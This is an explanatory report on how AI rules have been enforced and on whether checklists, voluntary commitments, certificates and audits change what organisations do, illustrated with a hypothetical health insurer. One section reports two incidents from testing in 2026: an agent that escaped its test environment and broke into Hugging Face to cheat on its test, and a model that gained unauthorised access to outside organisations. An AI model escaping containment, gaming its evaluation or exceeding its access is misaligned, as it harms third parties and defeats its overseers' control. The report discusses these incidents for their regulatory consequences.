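The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

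More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Virkkunen did not name any of them.

The letters were called a "simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, without first proving any other breach. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until August. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

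### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Office's most important case so far concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, explains that the agent got onto the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke in to cheat on the test it was taking. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

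Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the Office, also held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

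Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so on a plain reading the Act doesn't cover them, however much damage they caused.

One of several replies to this comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It argues that the exemption ends once a model is deployed anywhere, including inside the developer's own company. This matters because laboratories often use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for about six months. But staff may not yet be using a model for their work while it is being tested, so this argument may not cover the two incidents.

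*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion may not apply here, even though a model attacked real companies. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic planned to test a model on outside organisations' computers.

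Article 55 probably gives the Commission better support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. This duty would mean little if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. The exemption would also not help a company whose model was already on the market when the test took place. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so its release date could matter.

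On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

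### Who would check the insurer?

The AI Office would not normally supervise the insurer's summarising tool, because the insurer did not make the model inside it. National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, and financial institutions may have a separate authority. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so these authorities have not yet had to enforce them against health insurers.

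They may not all be ready by then. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A government could have chosen its authority without appearing on the list, so the count may exaggerate the delay. Still, applicants in the other 19 countries could not have used the list to find out where to complain. Marcelin also notes researchers' concern that so much national enforcement may lead to uneven treatment across the EU.

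### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Privacy authorities have had longer to act than the AI Office. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign on television and radio, in newspapers and online. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained its models without a valid legal ground, informed people poorly about the use of their data, failed to report a data breach to the regulator and had no system for checking users' ages. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

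ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court held that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, if a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT was launched, so any national authority could investigate it. In February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new subsidiary in Dublin as the company's EU establishment.

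The Garante argued that the rule did not apply to breaches that were complete before February 2024, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches. The court disagreed, relying on a European Data Protection Board opinion that if a company sets up its main establishment during an investigation, the authority there takes over every pending case. The case was still pending because the Garante had not made a final decision when Ireland recognised the subsidiary. The court split the legal costs because the question was new.

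A company can therefore move an unfinished case to another country by opening an office there. The rule is useful because a company could otherwise face 27 investigations of the same conduct. But it also gives companies an incentive to choose their regulator, and a case can be delayed by years when it is transferred. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The Italian allegations remain open, and ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will deal with them.

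### The fine on Replika's maker

The Garante had more scope to act against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that people use as a virtual friend or partner. It blocked the service in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal ground for using people's data and had no effective way to keep children out, although the company said minors could not use the service. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

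The €5 million fine concerned how Luka ran the service, so it did not settle when a company may train a model on personal data. Luka had no EU establishment to which the case could move, which shows how much a company's legal structure can affect the outcome.

### Ireland's interventions at Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has changed how two large companies train their models without fining either for its training practices. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The pause lasted almost a year, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's output.

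X was less cooperative. In August 2024 the Irish authority applied urgently to the country's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. This was the first time a lead authority had used this power over AI. X agreed to a permanent suspension, and the case ended in September without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts.

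Authorities outside the EU have taken similar action. Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of posts for AI training in July 2024 and set a daily fine for non-compliance. It lifted the ban about two months later, when Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT with three provincial authorities in 2023. The commissioner can publish findings and ask a court to enforce them but cannot impose a fine.

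### Are better products enough?

These interventions arguably worked. ChatGPT's users in Italy got a privacy notice and an opt-out 29 days after the ban, while the fine took another 18 months and then failed in court. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the investigations across Europe also added to the pressure on AI companies to open European offices and publish separate privacy policies for Europe. The Garante's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, still in force in March 2026, largely excluded it from the Italian market. An authority with few staff may protect more people by getting Meta to change a form than by spending five years on a legal case.

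The objection is that other companies learn little about the law from a negotiated change. As of March 2026, the Italian decision was the only final one in Europe covering the period of ChatGPT's launch, and the court had just annulled it. One privacy lawyer had heard an official from another country say that its own OpenAI decision was ready and would appear soon, but it never did. Authorities instead published a great deal of guidance, which describes how they read the law but doesn't show whether a court would agree.

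The few court rulings on training have not always favoured people who object to it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal ground for the training, partly because of the safeguards Meta had added. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after only a limited examination of the facts, so other courts may decide differently.

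Both sides are right about different companies. Regulators can negotiate with OpenAI, Meta and X because few companies are that large. They can't negotiate with each of the thousands of organisations that fine-tune a model, so those organisations need public decisions to learn from. The insurer, for instance, still can't look up a decision on whether masked letters about people's health are anonymous enough for training.

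Negotiation also works better when a company believes a fine would survive an appeal. In the same week as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon over its advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the authority had not properly assessed the company's fault or whether the fine was proportionate. Companies may conclude that a fine is worth contesting even when the facts are against them.

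### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a duty to test for bias takes effect. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with poor results if it publishes the summary and other discrimination laws allow it.

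For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest hadn't necessarily broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough influence over the result to make it exempt, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't check this decision, so they can't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

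The city did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's information line, 75% did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

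Complaints are a poor way to enforce these duties, because a rejected candidate usually doesn't know that software ranked her application. An employer that fails to notify candidates also makes a complaint about its missing audit less likely.

An employer faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Penalties for one tool could therefore reach about $546,500 in a year if the city imposed them. But the chance of being checked has been so low that the size of the penalty hardly matters.

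### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to delete models they built from data they obtained or used unlawfully. This remedy is potentially harsher than a fine.

In an early case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs, misled users about face recognition and kept photographs after people had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photographs and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models built from customers' images after its face recognition system wrongly identified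 people as shoplifters. It also agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years.

None of these three cases involved a large language model, and all ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate. That would be much harder to decide for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that thousands of other companies use. The question would also arise in the EU, where deletion must be proportionate.

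Deleting a model would be a much smaller loss for the insurer than for the maker of its open-weight model, because the insurer can cheaply repeat the fine-tuning without the unlawful letters. The insurer would be worse off if an authority ruled that it could not use any of the letters. If it can't identify which letters went into which version, it may also have to delete lawful models.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

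Companies have challenged some duties in court before anyone enforced them. xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak against its will, and that the law did not make clear how much detail companies had to disclose.

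In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. He accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued mostly in general terms and had not shown which secrets it would have to reveal. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle whether the law is constitutional, but xAI had to meet the same duty as its competitors in the meantime. The ruling also suggests that a developer who objects to disclosure will have to identify the information it wants to protect.

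### China's registration before release

In China, a company must register a public generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company assesses its own service and applies to the regulator's local office. If the local and national offices accept the application, the service gets a registration number and appears on a public list. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

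The assessment includes tests of the model's answers, for which the national standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Reviewers check at least 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The limit on wrongful refusals is a sensible idea for any regulator, but the standard also serves political censorship, so a service can fail because its answers are accurate.

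Registration solves one problem that New York has, because a regulator can compare the services on its list with those on the market. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Chinese regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered apps. It names the services it approves but not those it refuses, so outsiders can't tell how many unsafe models the system stops or how many lawful ones it delays. The insurer would probably need to register its public chat assistant in China, but it would not need to register its summarising tool, because only staff use it.

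### Enforcement so far

| Duty | Enforcer | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the risks of the most advanced models (AI Act) | AI Office | Requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and others; two formal investigations in preparation | No decision by early December 2026 |
| Publish a training summary and respect copyright (AI Act) | AI Office | Questions to more than 30 companies | More summaries published; no fine announced |
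| Meet the high-risk rules (AI Act) | National authorities | None yet; the rules start in December 2027 | Only 8 of 27 countries on the contact list in March 2026 |
| Have a legal ground and inform people: ChatGPT (GDPR) | Italian authority | Temporary ban in 2023; €15 million fine in 2024 | Product changed; court annulled the fine; merits undecided |
| Have a legal ground and protect children: Replika (GDPR) | Italian authority | Ban in 2023; €5 million fine in 2025 | Separate investigation into training |
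| Train lawfully on users' posts (GDPR) | Irish authority | Pressure on Meta; court action and later an inquiry against X | Meta paused and added safeguards; X agreed to stop using the disputed posts |
| Audit hiring tools for bias (Local Law 144) | New York City | Check of 32 companies | City found 1 breach; state auditors found at least 17 possible ones |
| Obtain and use data lawfully (US consumer and children's privacy law) | FTC | Orders to delete data and models | Companies accepted deletion in settlements |
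| Disclose training data (AB 2013) | No agency named in the law | xAI sued the attorney general | Judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 |
| Register a public AI service before launch (China) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Assessments before release; campaigns against offending products | 346 services registered by March 2025 |

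## Do checklists and voluntary promises change what organisations do?

Regulators have checked few organisations so far, so most employees will meet these duties as questions on an internal form or as public promises their company has made. A checklist sets out questions that a team must answer before it starts the next stage of its work. A company makes a voluntary promise to a government or to its customers, and usually judges for itself whether it has kept it.

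### What a checklist is good for

People under time pressure forget steps, and a checklist makes a missed step easier to notice. The best evidence comes from surgery. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals adopted a 19-item checklist. The study had no control hospitals, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

A checklist also gives junior staff a reason to object. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Fairness work at these companies mostly depended on individuals who happened to notice a problem. They worried that speaking up would harm their careers, and one described being "this annoying squeaky wheel". When a checklist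 requires staff to ask about fairness, raising a problem becomes part of their job. One participant had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users, where teams at first released products despite faults but began holding releases back once they had a clear checklist.

Completed forms also record who ticked each item and when. If the insurer's product owner ticked "tested for bias" on 3 May, an auditor knows whom to ask for the results and can see whether the test came before the launch.

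The participants described what they hoped a checklist would do, and Madaio and colleagues left testing their checklist on real products to later work.

### Why a completed form can mean little

The strongest evidence for caution also comes from surgery. Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths at 101 of these hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and trained their teams, while many in Ontario had mainly been told to report.

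*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar at a technology company whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules. The researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions during 2023. Most data scientists ignored the assessment templates. One filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped those on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied, so an auditor who saw only the finished forms could have mistaken it for the most careful team.

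Yes-or-no items can also hide difficult questions. The insurer could truthfully answer "yes" to "Is the training data representative?" if it meant representative of people who write letters. Prégent and Grinbaum use a checklist to train engineers and ethics reviewers, and see it as a way to help people who don't know where to begin. They accept that ethical judgement depends on context and that people may mistake a completed list for compliance, so they keep the list deliberately incomplete and have groups argue over it.

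Looking for possible harms works well at the design stage, and better prompts can help. Nahar and colleagues asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms from AI systems. Those who first read surprising, specific stories about a similar system spent ten times as long on the task as those given ordinary examples, and they found more kinds of harm. The experiment did not measure whether participants later built anything differently at work.

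A discussion is much harder to use for deciding whether to release a system, because it has no pass or fail result. Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of their checklist, partly because participants expected teams to game them. But teams can also game an item that has no threshold. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Fixing a threshold before the test at least prevents that. It therefore makes sense to use open questions early on and thresholds before release.

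### Can the people who fill in the form stop anything?

Governance jobs have become more formal since Madaio and colleagues ran their workshops. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The later studies describe dedicated roles, routine fairness tests and, at some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Governance teams are short of people and time, and managers push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so it describes the problem better than it shows what would solve it.

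Small companies have the same difficulty and fewer people to handle it. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop at a start-up where one governance officer had been doing the work alone. The workshop made this work visible to everyone, but seven of the eight participants agreed afterwards that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

Lack of board support does not seem to be the main obstacle, though a board can support AI governance without giving anyone the authority to refuse a release. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024. Only 10% named lack of board support as a problem in delivering AI governance, while 32% named budget constraints. Asked about reporting on the work, 44% said that AI governance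 had no clear mandate in their organisation and 61% that it had no tangible metrics.

Privacy teams, which often take on AI as well, may be getting smaller. In a survey by ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight in 2025, and half of respondents expected a budget cut within a year.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares several cases at AI developers and finds that ethical concerns often led to no change where oversight staff had no power to delay a project. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every organisation using advanced AI should state publicly who can stop a system and which named person is accountable for a decision to go ahead despite a serious warning. It compares this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station pauses the countdown.

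In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% said that their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly. The multinational studied by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and the influence of its AI charter depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts.

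### Promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

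The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but this does not fit its own results. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two-thirds and the other two scored at most one-third, so the average cannot exceed 17%.

Some high scores mean little. For example, fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI, the top scorer, had not published evidence that it gave its trust and safety teams real power. Only Google and Inflection had.

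Low scores don't prove that companies broke their promises. A company may guard its model weights well and prefer not to describe how, and most of the promises did not require it to publish anything. The scores also can't show what the promises changed, because nobody measured the companies beforehand. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a progress report six months after making such promises and identify what they did differently because of those promises.

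The commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve that had published a framework. The deadline made it easy to identify companies that had not published one, but the only penalty for missing it was embarrassment. A company can also change its own thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

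The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a regulator behind it, but it still leaves much to the judgement of the companies that sign it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. That is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking result. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to list where companies make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare them.

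Signing the Code made no visible difference to whether companies met their basic legal duty to publish a training summary. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Dublin researchers found no training summary from any of the six in January 2026. By December, after the power to fine took effect, they had graded summaries from all six.

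### What a certificate confirms

Certification seems to solve the problem of companies judging themselves. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor confirms that its AI management system meets the standard. The auditor first reviews the documents, then visits to check a sample of records and interview staff. Shorter visits follow each year, and the certificate normally lasts three years.

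The auditor does not certify that a model is accurate or fair, or that the company obtained its data lawfully. The company also chooses the scope of the certificate, so the insurer could have the system around its chat assistant certified and leave out the pricing summaries. A customer would notice only by reading the scope statement. Someone relying on the certificate should ask for that statement and for the list of controls the company left out. The full audit report would be more informative, but companies rarely publish it.

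A manufacturer can get its quality system approved while selling a substandard product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was filling them with industrial silicone and hiding this during inspections. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice later held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the implants, though they had to act on signs of a problem.

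The company also selects and pays its auditor. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and the rules forbid a certifier from advising a company on the same system it audits, but a strict auditor can still lose customers to a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with factories in Gujarat, India. For some factories, the researchers assigned the pollution auditor at random, paid the fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The incentives in AI audits are much the same, though nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on them.

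Another weakness of early AI audits was how companies presented them. In 2021 HireVue, which sells job interview software, announced that an independent audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the audit had examined only the software's use in hiring people early in their careers.

Demand for audits will probably grow faster than their quality. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton sells such services, so it benefits when leaders worry about audits, but the figure suggests that many companies expect an auditor to ask for evidence they don't have.

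### Pressure from buyers, insurers and investors

Customers can put more pressure on an organisation than most governance staff can, because they can refuse to buy. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining a model's outputs gained support once customers visibly asked for it. But at the company that Nahar and colleagues observed, customer demand also led staff to fill in templates afterwards. Buyers therefore need to ask for test results and the right to repeat a test, rather than just completed forms. A large employer that buys health cover for its staff could demand this from the insurer, but the insurer has much less influence over a company whose model it downloaded for free.

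Liability insurers can use their prices to press companies to be more careful. After heavy losses from ransomware, many made basic security measures a condition of cyber insurance. With AI, some have started by asking to exclude it from their cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that WR Berkley and Great American were among the insurers seeking permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because it has to pay for its own mistakes, but doesn't show which controls would help. Insurers can reflect the value of those controls in their prices only once they have enough claims to learn from.

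Investors have mostly asked for information. At Apple's annual meeting in 2024, 37.5% of votes supported a proposal asking the company to report on its use of AI. The proposal failed, and such proposals rarely bind a company even when they pass.

### Speaking out and resigning

Employees often know that a form is false long before an auditor does. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has explicitly protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. Companies with 50 or more employees must already have an internal reporting channel. These protections cover breaches of law, so an employee who reports only a broken voluntary promise may be less safe. Companies can also discourage criticism by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened them with the loss of their vested shares if they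 refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

Some people resign instead. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with the work behind them, so the criticism deserves weight, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the evidence. A resignation can attract attention for a few weeks, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next release.

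### Rewriting one item for the insurer

This evidence suggests that an item must meet four conditions to change what an organisation does. It needs a named owner, because people easily neglect a duty they share. Someone outside the team must be able to inspect the evidence, and the threshold must be fixed before anyone sees the result. Failure must also have a consequence that the team cannot waive.

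Suppose the insurer's release form asks, "Have we removed personal details from the training letters? Yes/No." The item meets none of the four. A version that meets them all might read:

> Before each fine-tuning run, internal audit draws 3,000 masked letters at random and hides 20 unmasked ones among them. Two readers from outside the data team check every letter. Jana Weber, head of customer data, may start the run only if the readers catch at least 19 of the 20 unmasked letters and find no name, address or diagnosis in the 3,000 masked ones. If they find any, the training account stays locked until an improved masking program passes on a fresh sample. Only the board can lift the lock, and it must record its reasons. Internal audit keeps the program version, the letters' reference numbers and the readers' marks so an outside auditor can repeat the check.

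The hidden letters test whether the readers notice faults. Without that test, a report of "no faults found" would mean little. The fresh sample stops the data team from correcting only the letters that failed.

Finding no misses in 3,000 letters suggests, by the rule of three, that the program misses fewer than one letter in 1,000, or 2,000 of the two million. A program that misses one in 200 would have almost no chance of passing. But a good program that misses only one in 3,000 would still fail 63% of the time. Reading 10,000 letters and allowing four misses would give about the same protection and let that good program pass three times in four. At two minutes a letter for each reader, this larger test would take 667 hours instead of 200. The board should choose between the two tests before anyone reads the first letter.

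Even if the program passed, the insurer would still need customers' consent. It would also need a second item on whether the masked letters are still useful for training, because a program that blanked out every word would pass the first.
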